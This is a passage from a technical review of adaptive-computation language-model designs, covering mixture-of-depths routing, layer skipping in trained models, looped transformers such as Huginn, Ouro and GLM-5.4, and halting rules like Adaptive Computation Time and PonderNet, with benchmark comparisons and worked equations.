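$$c\leftarrow 0.999\,c+0.001\times(k\text{-th largest score in the batch})$$

The method reached a loss of 2.844 without needing large pools at generation time. The number of tokens per expert then varies around its target. The method should also work for mixture-of-depths, which is in effect a single expert that tokens can bypass, but Sun and colleagues didn't test that.

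### Results at equal training compute

Raposo and colleagues gave each design the same total amount of training computation and looked for the best model size. Across models of 60 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture-of-depths models were larger than the best ordinary ones and predicted text up to 1.5% better. The method can also be used to make a model faster. One model with 220 million parameters slightly outperformed the best ordinary model of the same size and completed training steps more than 60% faster. Each step used less computation, so the model trained for more steps and took about as long overall. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having seen more text.

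Raposo and colleagues put the speedup during generation at 50% or more per step. Their generation test supports this figure only indirectly, because they reported prediction quality and the amount of arithmetic but not how long each step took.

Dong and colleagues made a similar comparison that also included mixture-of-experts and their own design, X-MoD. Here "active" parameters are the ones an average token passes through, 1.65 billion in every row, and all four models had the same training compute:

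| Model | Total parameters | Arithmetic per token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.65 billion | 100% | 2.531 |
| Mixture-of-depths | 2.67 billion | 93% | 2.502 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 9.28 billion | 100% | 2.367 |
| X-MoD | 8.31 billion | 57% | 2.359 |

Mixture-of-depths still beat the ordinary transformer, but by only 0.029, compared with 0.081 for models a third of the size. Mixture-of-experts did much better than both. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the alternating layers. If each routed layer takes 1/*K* of the tokens, then a pair of layers stores two layers of weights and an average token uses 1 + 1/*K* of them, so the ratio of total to active parameters is

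$$\frac{2}{1+1/K}<2$$

X-MoD removes this ceiling, which mixture-of-experts models don't have, by stacking many routed layers between full ones. In the version shown, 32 routed layers each process an eighth of the tokens, so an average token goes through four of them. Without correction, the routed layers tend to select the same few tokens. X-MoD counteracts this by lowering a token's score each time a layer selects it, until the next full layer resets the penalty.

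### Adding skipping to a finished model

These models all learned to route from the start of training. Most people who want a faster model already have a trained one, and adding routing to it is harder. In *MoDification*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) converted Llama 2 7B to ordinary mixture-of-depths with about 10 billion tokens of further training. The converted model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 45.0% to 25.5%, about chance level, and it solved none of the school mathematics problems. It was also slower, taking 21.6 seconds compared with the original's 14.5.

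Zhang and colleagues blame top-*k*, which takes time to compute and makes every routed layer process the same number of tokens, however important the layer is. MoDification instead processes a token in a layer whenever the token's score exceeds a threshold of about 0.5, and it adds a training penalty for heavy use of the layers. It still routes every other layer as a whole. The converted Llama 2 7B scored 36.4% on the knowledge test and took 13.5 seconds, a poor trade-off for most purposes. The largest speedup was about 1.2 times, on long texts.

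*Router-Tuning* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only the routers, which takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The routers mainly skip attention, either for single tokens or for a whole sequence at once. With routers on half the attention layers of Llama 3 8B, and half the inputs skipping those layers, whole-sequence decisions made the model 1.21 times as fast and lowered its average score from 69.7 to 69.4. Skipping feed-forward networks instead lowered the average to 61.8, and skipping entire layers lowered it to 61.3.

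Those averages come from multiple-choice and similar tests, where an error cannot affect later text. *DiffSkip* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) trained the same kind of whole-sequence router to skip eight feed-forward networks in a version of Llama 3 8B. The resulting model solved 0.4% of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.9% for the original.

DiffSkip also skips only feed-forward networks, but it decides separately for each token and gives its router more informative input. Luo and colleagues noticed that in most layers, attention and the feed-forward network change a token's state in similar directions. Their router therefore uses the change made by attention to estimate whether the feed-forward network is worth computing. A token that skips the network goes through an adapter, a feed-forward network one-sixteenth as wide, which keeps its state compatible with those of other tokens.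 When skipping four networks, the model kept 99.0% of its original performance with adapters but only 23% without them. When skipping eight with adapters, it kept 91.3%.

The same three researchers built FlexiDepth, which they describe in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (2025). It can skip both attention and the feed-forward network in any of the upper 16 layers of Llama 3 8B. Here too the original weights stay fixed and skipping tokens go through an adapter. They also still compute their keys and values for the skipped layer, so the KV cache has no gaps. Training penalises the squared sum of a token's gate scores *g* over the layers:

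$$\mathcal L_{\text{skip}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{\ell}g_t^{\ell}\Big)^2$$

Squaring means each extra layer adds more to the penalty than the last, which makes the routers less likely to use all layers or none. With eight layers skipped, FlexiDepth kept 100.7% of the original model's average performance, but its score fell from 67.3% to 61.6% on the knowledge test and rose from 29.9% to 34.1% in programming. None of these tests measures refusals.

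All four methods use thresholds, so the total compute depends on the input again. FlexiDepth used an average of 22 layers per token to copy a paragraph, 29 to summarise it and 30 to continue it. In sums, tokens to the right of the equals sign used more layers than those to the left.

### Getting real speed from skipped layers

Neither FlexiDepth nor DiffSkip makes generation faster by itself. *vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) reports that FlexiDepth, in a standard generation loop, was 21.0% slower than its base model with one request and 14.6% slower with eight. With one request, running the routers took more time than skipping layers saved. With eight, FlexiDepth had the same batching problem as early exit.

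The vSkipper serving system sorts the tokens at each layer into those that run it and those that skip it, processes each group together, and puts the results back in order. With vSkipper, FlexiDepth completed mathematics requests in 36.8% less time on average than the same serving software without skipping when the server was close to its maximum load. Much of this saving came from shorter queues. At three-quarters of the maximum load, the saving was 6.6%, and on an overloaded server, throughput rose by 11.3%.

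vSkipper uses the routers only when it expects to save time, which while generating means when the server is busy. A request can even start at full depth and switch to skipping partway through its answer. The depth at which a model answers a prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using it, which complicates any test of its behaviour.

### Routing by attention, and a confusing name

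Gadhikar, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need for Mixture-of-Depths Routing*, do without a trained router. They score a token by the attention it received in the previous layer, averaged over all *N* tokens and all *H* of the layer's parallel attention comparisons:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{HN}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_{h,ji}$$

where *α<sub>h,ji</sub>* is the weight that token *j* gives to token *i*. There are no router weights to train, so the layer's output needs no multiplication by the score, and a finished model changes less on conversion. One image classifier reached 78% accuracy before any further training. After training, the largest classifier scored 82.8% at half capacity, against 82.0% with an ordinary router. All these tests used images, where every token is available at once. In a language model the newest token has received no attention from later ones,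 so the score would need some adjustment before it could guide generation.

*Mixture-of-Depths Attention* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different mechanism from mixture-of-depths, despite its name. Each token attends to its own keys and values from earlier layers as well as to the other tokens in the current layer, so that later layers can recover information that has faded. Every layer still processes every token, and the method increases the model's arithmetic by 3.7%.

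### What developers have taken up

Researchers have continued to vary what routers do. *SkipGPT* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes separate routing decisions for attention and the feed-forward network. The routers in *Dr.LLM* can repeat a layer as well as skip it. Bae's Mixture-of-Recursions uses top-*k* selection to decide which tokens go through another loop.

The large released model closest to mixture-of-depths seems to be LongCat-Flash, from the Chinese company Meituan. It resembles a variant that Raposo and colleagues tried, in which a mixture-of-experts layer includes some "experts" that do nothing. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the router assigns every token the same number of experts, but some of them do no computation, so the amount of computation varies by token. An average token uses about eight working experts and 27 billion active parameters.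 The smaller LongCat-Flash-Lite has 256 working experts and 128 idle ones in each layer, and its router picks 12 for each token. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) reports that this model uses 2.9 to 4.5 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters per token. Unlike in mixture-of-depths, every token still goes through attention in every layer, because the idle experts replace only feed-forward computation.

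## Looped transformers: running the same layers several times

Looping increases the computation each token receives without adding weights, whereas early exit and layer skipping reduce that computation. A looped transformer repeatedly applies a shared block *f* to the block's previous output *h<sub>k</sub>* and the input *x*, using the update *h*<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *f*(*h<sub>k</sub>*, *x*).

The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer, which Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018. It applies a single layer repeatedly, either for a fixed number of passes or until each token meets a stopping test. Later designs usually repeat a group of layers. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that Raschka describes, runs its whole stack of 22 layers twice. SenseNova-Loop-9B-Preview repeats only the middle of its stack. *LoopZip* (2026) reports that the model has 32 layers and runs layers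 4 to 27 twice, for a total of 56 layer applications. LoopVL-1B uses nested loops. Each cycle runs one 16-layer stack three times and another 16-layer stack once, and the model runs two cycles, for a total of 128 layer applications.

### Repeating over depth, not over text

Recurrent neural networks, the older design for text, also reuse their weights. They carry a state from one token to the next:

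$$s_t=g(s_{t-1},x_t)$$

Before a recurrent network can process the 500th token, it must process the first 499 in order and fit whatever it retains of them into one fixed-size state. A looped transformer instead repeats layers, and each pass updates the states of all the tokens in a prompt together. Attention still lets each token draw on earlier ones. The number of sequential steps for a prompt therefore depends on the loop count, not the length of the text. However, the KV cache still grows with the text, as in any transformer.

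A model can do both. The Full-bandwidth Transformer, an August 2026 design that Raschka also covers, mixes each token's final state into the input for the next token.

### Huginn: a loop of adjustable length

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, present Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight stored layers. Two entry layers *P* turn the text into a sequence of vectors *e*. Four middle layers form the repeated block *f*, and two exit layers *C* turn the last state into a prediction. For a loop count of *r*:

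$$e=P(x),\qquad h_0\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad h_{k+1}=f(h_k,e),\qquad p=C(h_r)$$

It looks odd that the loop starts from random numbers and that the block receives *e* on every pass, not just the first.

Geiping and colleagues explain the second by comparison with gradient descent, which improves a guess by repeating one simple step. Suppose the step moves a number *h* halfway towards the input *x*:

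$$h_{k+1}=h_k-\tfrac12(h_k-x)$$

With *x* = 10 and a start at 0, *h* goes to 5, 7.5 and 8.75. From 30, it goes to 20, 15 and 12.5. Both sequences approach 10 because every step uses *x*. If *x* were only the starting value, later steps would have nothing to correct *h* against. The random start encourages the same behaviour, since the block has to learn to reach a good state from any starting point.

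Huginn's block joins *h* and *e* end to end, and a learned matrix maps the result back to their original length. Adding the two vectors instead worked equally well in small models but worse in large ones.

To make the model usable at many depths, the developers drew the loop count at random during training:

$$\tau\sim\mathcal N\big(\log\bar r-\tfrac12\sigma_r^2,\ \sigma_r^2\big),\qquad r\sim\mathrm{Poisson}(e^{\tau})+1$$

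The target average *r̄* was 32, with most draws below that and a few much higher. Training normally works backwards through every step, which requires storing all the intermediate states. Here it went back through only the last eight passes, so a draw of 100 passes used no more memory than a draw of 10. The entry layers still learned from every example because their output feeds into each pass.

Huginn was trained on about 800 billion tokens, heavily weighted towards code and mathematics. The table shows how its scores on four tests changed with the number of loops: two sets of school science questions (ARC), a test of choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and a broad knowledge test (MMLU). Random guessing gives 25% on all four.

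| Loop count | Layer applications | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 49.1% | 28.0% | 43.5% | 23.4% |
| 8 | 36 | 65.1% | 35.2% | 58.5% | 25.3% |
| 16 | 68 | 69.5% | 37.7% | 64.7% | 31.3% |
| 32 | 132 | 69.9% | 38.2% | 65.2% | 31.4% |

Going from 16 loops to 32 nearly doubles the computation and adds about half a point at most. Mathematics needs more loops. *Not All Loops Cost the Same* (2026) reports Huginn's scores on 1,319 problems, apparently the GSM8K set of school mathematics, which has the same number. Huginn scored about 2% with four loops, 7.6% with eight and 20% at the highest counts. With eight loops, it reached 90% of its full HellaSwag score but little more than a third of its full mathematics score.

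Huginn's absolute scores are less impressive. Its repeated block has about 1.5 billion parameters, so 32 passes take roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model. With 32 passes, Huginn scored 69.9% on ARC-Easy, above the older Pythia-12B's 63.2%. OLMo 2, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, scored 82.8% on ARC-Easy and 60.6% on MMLU. It was trained on five times as much text, so the comparison doesn't show whether looping caused the gap, but it does show that a lot of computation per token isn't enough on its own to make a model competitive.

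### Ouro: four passes and far more data

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained their Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn's. The two sizes have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Ouro has no separate entry and exit layers. If *M* is the full stack, four loops give

$$F^{(4)}=\mathrm{head}\circ M\circ M\circ M\circ M\circ\mathrm{embed}$$

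The 48 layers of the larger model therefore make 192 layer applications. Nothing re-injects the input, which enters once, as the starting state. Training attaches the output head after every pass and scores all the resulting predictions, so each pass has to leave behind a state the head can read. (A learned gate can also stop the loop early.)

The two sizes match ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks while storing far fewer weights. They probably don't save any computation, because four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10 billion.

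Looping does not seem to help a model store more knowledge. In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped models were much better at combining stored facts, such as finding a person's employer and then the city where that employer is headquartered. *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 paper that Raschka summarises, similarly reports that reusing layers improved multi-step mathematics but left memorisation almost unchanged.

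### Where extra loops stop helping

Huginn's table comes from one model run at different depths. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*, instead trained separate 7-billion-parameter coding models with one, two, three and four loops, each on 18 trillion tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in open-source software, the model with one loop, which repeats no layers, scored 43.0%. The model with two loops scored 64.4%, but the one with three scored only 27.6%.

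To find out why, the developers compared each update to the internal state with the one before it:

$$\cos\theta^{(r)}=\frac{(h^{(r)}-h^{(r-1)})\cdot(h^{(r-1)}-h^{(r-2)})}{\lVert h^{(r)}-h^{(r-1)}\rVert\,\lVert h^{(r-1)}-h^{(r-2)}\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means successive loops keep moving the state in the same direction, and a negative value means one loop partly undoes the previous loop's change. The second loop made the most useful changes. Later loops made smaller updates that swung back and forth, and the states of different tokens became less varied.

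Part of the trouble comes from a trick that makes these models fast. Ordinary loops have to run one after another. The LoopCoder-v2 models instead start each later loop from the token's own embedding plus the *previous* token's state:

$$h^{(r)}_i=f\big(\mathrm{embed}(x_i)+h^{(r-1)}_{i-1}\big)$$

The hardware can then run the loops in parallel, in about the time one loop takes. But each token continues from its neighbour's output instead of its own, and Yang and colleagues estimate that this mismatch does about the same damage at every loop, while each extra loop helps less. Their result is therefore weak evidence against a third loop in other designs. Even in their design, the fall to 27.6% is larger than a fixed penalty would suggest. The whole family of models took a million GPU-hours, so repeating the runs to rule out bad luck would take a lot of compute.

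Nanbeige's developers settled on two loops after finding that further passes brought small gains and made training slower and less stable. Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model, also uses two.

### What a looped block can compute

Some problems consist of one operation repeated, and a looped block suits them well. Imagine a list in which every entry points to another entry, and the task is to find where a long chain of pointers leads. One way is to follow them one at a time. A faster way is for every entry to look up the entry it points to and copy that entry's pointer:

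$$p_{k+1}(i)=p_k\big(p_k(i)\big)$$

Each pointer covers two hops after one pass, four after two, and 1,024 after ten. Attention can do the lookups, and every pass applies the same rule, so one set of weights is enough.

Saunshi and colleagues (2025) showed in theory and experiment, in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, that looped transformers can match much deeper ordinary ones on reasoning tasks. They also proved that, with suitable weights, *m* loops can reproduce *m* steps of chain of thought. Roughly, the construction leaves blank positions after the question where the reasoning tokens would go. Each pass through the block computes the next token and puts it in the first blank position, leaving the other positions unchanged. A looped model can therefore carry out the steps without writing them down. On the pointer problem, it can need far fewer steps than a chain of thought that follows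 one pointer per token, because each pass updates every position at once.

In principle a looped block can imitate any ordinary stack of layers *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F<sub>L</sub>*. Put all of them side by side in one very wide block, let the state carry a counter, and use the counter to switch on one at a time:

$$h_{k+1}=h_k+\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf 1[\,i=k+1\,]\;F_i(h_k)$$

This reproduces the original exactly but saves no memory, because the wide block stores just as many weights. Looping saves memory only to the extent that the steps of a problem are similar. The proofs also establish only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

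### Why training becomes unstable

A small error in an ordinary layer happens once. In a looped block it happens on every pass, and it compounds. Suppose that, to a first approximation, a pass multiplies the old state by a matrix *A* and adds something that depends on the input:

$$h_{k+1}\approx A\,h_k+B\,e$$

Thirty-two passes multiply the starting state by *A*<sup>32</sup>. If *A* stretches some direction by a factor of 1.1, the state grows 21-fold in that direction, while a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to 3% of its original size. Gradients pass back through the same matrix during training, so they can explode or vanish too.

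The state also grows because layers add their output to it, and a layer that runs repeatedly tends to add similar vectors each time. Sixteen identical updates add up to a vector sixteen times as long as one of them, compared with about four times as long for sixteen unrelated updates of equal size.

Normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, keeps this under control. Huginn applies it before and after attention and the feed-forward network in each layer, and once more at the end of the block. Geiping and colleagues found that almost any arrangement worked in small models, but training the loop at full scale required this one. The models in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) instead use learned gates, which are single numbers that scale down what attention and the feed-forward network add from the second pass on.

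Parcae, a 2026 design by Prairie and colleagues, goes after the matrix *A*. It makes *A* diagonal and writes each entry as

$$A_{jj}=e^{-\Delta_j a_j},\qquad \Delta_j>0,\ a_j>0$$

The result lies between 0 and 1 for any learned values of Δ and *a*, so the carried-over state can't grow from pass to pass. Attention and the feed-forward network can still add large vectors, but they no longer add them to a state that is already exploding.

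### Equal parameters or equal compute?

Most of the enthusiasm for looping, and most of the confusion about it, comes from comparisons that hold different things equal. A model that runs 12 layers twice should outperform an ordinary 12-layer model because it does twice the computation. An ordinary 24-layer model is a fairer comparison in terms of compute.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports both comparisons, using the same training data. On all 12 benchmarks, its looped model beat an ordinary model with the same number of parameters. It came within about a point of an ordinary model 2.7 times its size (3.9 billion parameters) on mathematics and reading comprehension, but fell behind on knowledge and common sense. The looped model needs less memory than this larger model, but it does the same amount of computation to answer and took more computation to train.

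In an ordinary dense model, an extra layer adds both weights and computation, while looping adds computation without adding weights. Mixture-of-experts models already separate the two without looping, because most of their experts are unused for any one token. SMELT, a study from September 2026, looped such models while holding compute per token, parameters and KV cache roughly constant. It narrowed the layers to offset the compute of the extra passes, then added experts to restore the parameter count. From fitted curves, SMELT estimated that the looped models need 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same quality. Raschka concluded from this that looping is clearly worthwhile.

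In *LoopTitan*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026) suspected that SMELT's gains came from something other than reusing weights, because its recipe changes several things at once. They started from an ordinary 12-layer mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion parameters and applied the changes in order, leaving weight reuse until last. Just before that last step, the model had 18 layer applications, like the looped one. Every layer had its own weights, and the middle layers had half as many experts each. The table gives the change in loss at each step, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, for two optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights in training). Negative numbers are improvements.

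| Change | With AdamW | With Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper, narrower network with smaller experts | −4.5 | −3.0 |
| Moving experts to the outer layers, halving what middle layers add | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| Reusing the middle layers' weights | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Whole recipe | −6.3 | −3.2 |

The last step had no effect beyond noise. Most of the gain came from the network's shape, which an ordinary model can also have. The shape accounted for about 70% of the gain under AdamW, with the halving accounting for the rest, and almost all of it under Muon.

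Even the halving turns out to have little to do with loops. Scaling a layer's output by *a* is the same as scaling its last weight matrix *W*, so it doesn't change what the network can represent. Tian and colleagues proved that it amounts to a change of training settings:

$$(a;\ W_0,\ \eta,\ \lambda)\ \Longleftrightarrow\ (1;\ aW_0,\ a\eta,\ \lambda/a)$$

where *W*<sub>0</sub> is the matrix at the start, *η* the learning rate and *λ* the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Halving the output thus acts as a lower learning rate for those layers. That helps under AdamW, whose steps are uneven across layers, and not under Muon, whose steps are nearly equal. Switching the ordinary model from AdamW to Muon improved it by 23.6 thousandths, almost four times as much as the whole looped recipe did.

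In another test, the looped model used more compute. Running the middle six layers of the 12-layer model a second time took 31% more computation and lowered the loss by 0.0115 under Muon, compared with 0.0093 for doubling the number of experts. But an ordinary 18-layer model with the same number of parameters and the same compute lowered it by 0.0104, so about nine-tenths of the benefit came from the extra depth rather than from reusing layers.

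This is the most careful test so far, though a small one. Its largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 24 billion tokens, while SMELT went up to 54 billion parameters outside the embeddings. SMELT also found an ordinary 18-layer model slightly worse than a 12-layer one, whereas Tian and colleagues found it better. SMELT trained its models for much longer relative to their size, with up to about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, compared with 25 for Tian and colleagues. Deep ordinary stacks may therefore lose their advantage in long training, and shared weights may matter more there, but nobody has shown this yet.

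### Memory and delay

Looping doesn't shrink the KV cache. On a busy server, the cache matters more than the weights because the server loads the weights once for all users but needs a separate cache for each conversation. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) gives the example of a model that runs 24 layers four times and needs a KV cache as large as a 96-layer model's.

Keeping only the last loop's keys and values and using them for every loop cuts the cache to a quarter, but in the same paper it also cut the score on school mathematics to zero. The states evidently differ too much between loops for one set of keys and values to serve them all. The method that worked stored one compact vector per token and rebuilt each loop's keys and values from it with a separate matrix. Sharing one cache between Nanbeige's two passes also made the model worse, so its developers released the version with separate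 caches.

Another option is to keep the *first* pass's entries, as one variant in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* does, so that later passes compute only new queries. The cache stays as small as an unlooped model's, but a token can no longer attend to what later passes computed for other tokens. As a compromise, the LoopCoder-v2 models attend to the first loop's cache for the whole text and to the current loop's entries for the latest 64 tokens, with a learned gate balancing the two.

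### Looping a finished model

*Closing the Loop* reports that repeating the layers of Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary open model, without training it to loop brings no refinement. This isn't surprising, since the last layer has learned to prepare states for the output head and the first layer has learned to read fresh embeddings.

Some further training fixes this. The same paper added one learned number, used to mix the token's original embedding back into each pass, much as Huginn re-injects its input. It also changed the loss so that the model learned to predict from several passes. After this training, the looped Qwen beat the original on most benchmarks, even when the original had the same extra training. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) converted six models from three families and reported consistent gains across nine mathematics and coding benchmarks.

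It is less clear whether converting an existing model works better than training a looped one from scratch. Nanbeige's developers tried both and got the better model from scratch, but the company that built the largest looped model with a public design concluded that conversion works better.

### GLM-5.4

In November 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it made by training GLM-5 further so that 28 of the model's middle layers run twice. GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them per token, according to its model card. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs about as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

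According to *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, Z.ai said it did not start from scratch because looped models trained that way had done worse than ordinary transformers at equal compute. DonanımHaber's Turkish report, *Yapay zekâda ezber bozan mimari*, says instead that converting an existing model beat training a looped one from scratch with the same compute. Both can be true, but only the first has Z.ai admitting a weakness in looping itself. That admission fits what *Closing the Loop* found with much smaller models.

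Z.ai tested the conversion on a model with 30 billion parameters. According to the Korean OhmyNews article *카파시의 질문 "검색하는 AI는 아무것도 쌓지 않는다"*, training compute rose by about 10%, and the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 19.17 to 30.42. But the looped model also does more computation on every token, so the proper comparison is an ordinary model with extra layers. In the *LoopTitan* experiments, such a model achieved most of the gain. This may not matter much to a company that already owns a 744-billion-parameter model, because conversion adds depth without training from scratch or storing more weights.

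To limit the cache's size, the second pass reuses the first pass's entries for distant text and stores new ones only for a window of recent tokens. It also attends to the same earlier tokens that were selected in the first pass. Another mechanism adjusts how much the second pass can change each token's state, so a hard token can get a larger update but not more computation. ITHome's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* reports that Z.ai opened the model to outside developers on 2 December at the same price as its predecessor. The company plans to publish the weights after it finishes its safety work.

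So far the loop count is the same for easy and hard text. Inc. Russia reports that Z.ai is studying how to give harder tasks more loops, and that its next model will have more parameters and more depth.

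## How a network decides when to stop looping

A looped model that gives harder text more loops needs an exit rule, and most of today's learned rules are based on a method older than the transformer.

### Adaptive Computation Time

In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let a recurrent network update its state several times before moving on to the next input. After each update *n*, a small learned unit turns the state into a halting score *s<sub>n</sub>* between 0 and 1. The network adds up the scores and stops at the first step *N* where the total reaches about one:

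$$N=\min\Big\{n:\ \sum_{k=1}^{n}s_k\ge 1-\varepsilon\Big\},\qquad R=1-\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}s_k$$

Here *ε* is 0.01, which allows the network to stop after a single step. The final output is a weighted average of all the steps' outputs. Each step's weight is its score, except that the last step gets the remainder *R*, so that the weights sum to one.

Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The running total goes from 0.1 to 0.4 to 1.1, so the network stops at step 3. The three outputs have weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

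Without a penalty for extra steps, training would push the network to compute for as long as possible. Graves therefore added a ponder cost of *N* + *R* to the loss, multiplied by a penalty *τ*. In the example, the ponder cost is 3 + 0.6 = 3.6. It includes the remainder *R* because *N* changes only in whole steps and so gives gradient descent no useful gradient, whereas *R* falls smoothly as the earlier scores rise. A first score of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would lower the ponder cost to 3.5, and once the first two scores total 0.99, the network stops a step sooner.

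In one test, networks had to tell whether a list of up to 64 non-zero numbers contained an odd number of ones. A network without the method got almost 40% of the lists wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With the method and a small penalty, the error fell below 5%. However, the results depended heavily on the size of the penalty, *τ*, and Graves saw no obvious way to choose it.

### PonderNet

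Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, kept the scores but changed what they mean. Each score is now the probability of stopping at this step, given that the network hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step *n* is therefore

$$p_n=s_n\prod_{k=1}^{n-1}(1-s_k)$$

The same three scores now give a different result:

| Step | Score | Weight in Adaptive Computation Time | Probability of stopping in PonderNet |
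|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441 |
| Later | – | 0 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.189 |

PonderNet doesn't average its outputs. It draws at random at each step, using the score as the probability, and returns the output of the step where it stops. Training scores the prediction from every step separately:

$$L=\sum_n p_n L_n+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_G)$$

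*L<sub>n</sub>* is the loss of the prediction at step *n*. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. The geometric prior *p<sub>G</sub>* is what the stopping probabilities would be if the chance of stopping were the same at every step. For example, a chance of 0.2 means five steps on average. The prior is easier to set than *τ*, and a poor choice does less harm. With a prior average of ten steps, the network still learned to use about three. It failed only when the prior average was close to one.

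Banino and colleagues also trained networks on lists with up to 48 non-zero numbers and tested them on lists with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost always right and increased its steps to about five, while Adaptive Computation Time did no better than chance.

### The predicted average and the loops a model runs

Current looped models mostly replace PonderNet's random draw with a threshold, so a token stops once its stopping probabilities add up to, say, 90%. In the example, if the model allows at most four steps, the running total is 0.1, 0.37, 0.811 and then 1. The token runs all four steps, although its average stopping time is only 2.7 steps.

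Graves had already found an extreme version of this. When training penalised the expected number of steps, the networks learned to give a first score just below the stopping threshold, then zeros, then one high score much later. With scores of 0.98 at step 1 and 0.9 at step 10, the expected number of steps is about 1.2, but the network computes ten. The networks also made the last output vector so large that it dominated the average.

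*Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, Apple, 2026) measured how often this happens in ordinary training, using models of 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters with up to eight loops. When training averaged the states from all the loops, much as Adaptive Computation Time does, the gates predicted fewer than four loops per token, but tokens went through 7.6 to 7.9 loops under the 90% rule.

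A lower threshold stops tokens sooner but makes predictions much worse, because the training loss was computed only on the average state, not on the single state that an early exit uses. Even after all eight loops, using the last state instead of the average raised the loss by 0.17 to 0.20 bits per byte. For comparison, the difference in loss between the study's smallest and largest models was 0.24 bits per byte.

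Scoring every loop, as PonderNet does, fixes this but isn't enough to make tokens stop early. Each loop's loss is weighted by the probability the gate assigns to it, so training mainly improves the loops that already have a high probability. With a weak prior (*β* = 0.01), tokens ran more than six loops even when the threshold was only 5%, compared with about three loops when *β* was 0.1 and the threshold was 30%.

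### Ouro's exit gate

Zhu and colleagues describe the same feedback in Ouro. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate moves probability towards them, they get more training, and they improve further until everything sits on the last loop. Ouro's loss counteracts this by rewarding entropy, which is highest when the gate spreads its probability evenly over the loops:

$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{4}p_t L_t-\beta H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

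This is equivalent to PonderNet's loss with a uniform prior instead of a geometric one, so it has no built-in bias toward few loops.

In a second training stage, the developers freeze the model and train only the gate. They measure how much each loop reduces the loss for a token, call this improvement *I*, and turn it into a target probability of continuing:

$$w=\sigma\big(50\,(I-0.005)\big)$$

An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, which is a strong signal for the gate to continue. An improvement of zero gives 0.44, so the gate never gets a strong signal to stop.

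On the MMLU knowledge test, Ouro 1.4B scored about 67.4% with all four loops and 66% when the gate stopped it after an average of 2.5. A simpler rule, which stops when the internal state changes by less than a set amount, scored within one or two points of the gate. When Wu and colleagues looked for a saving that left the 2.6B model's text prediction practically unchanged, tokens still ran 3.55 of the four loops on average.

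### Huginn's untrained rule

Geiping and colleagues stop Huginn, which has no gate, when the KL divergence between its predictions after two successive loops falls below 0.0005. If the model is choosing between two words and the probability of the first goes from 80% to 81%, the divergence is about 0.0003 and looping stops. A move from 80% to 82% gives about 0.0013, so looping continues.

The rule measures how quickly a prediction settles, which isn't quite the same as difficulty. Huginn took 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. Early exits barely changed its score on a conversation test, which was 5.56 with them and 5.63 without. Starting each token's loop from the previous token's final state instead of random numbers saved another one or two loops.

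### Mixture-of-Recursions

Routers can also decide which tokens go through each loop, as they do for layers in mixture-of-depths. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this in models trained from scratch. In the first, a router before each loop picks the highest-scoring tokens, and a token that misses one loop can't rejoin later. With three loops, all the tokens go through the first, two-thirds through the second and one-third through the third. Tokens average two loops each, so the shared block does a third less computation than if every token ran all three. As in mixture-of-depths, whether a token is picked can depend on the scores of later tokens, which aren't available when the model is generating text.

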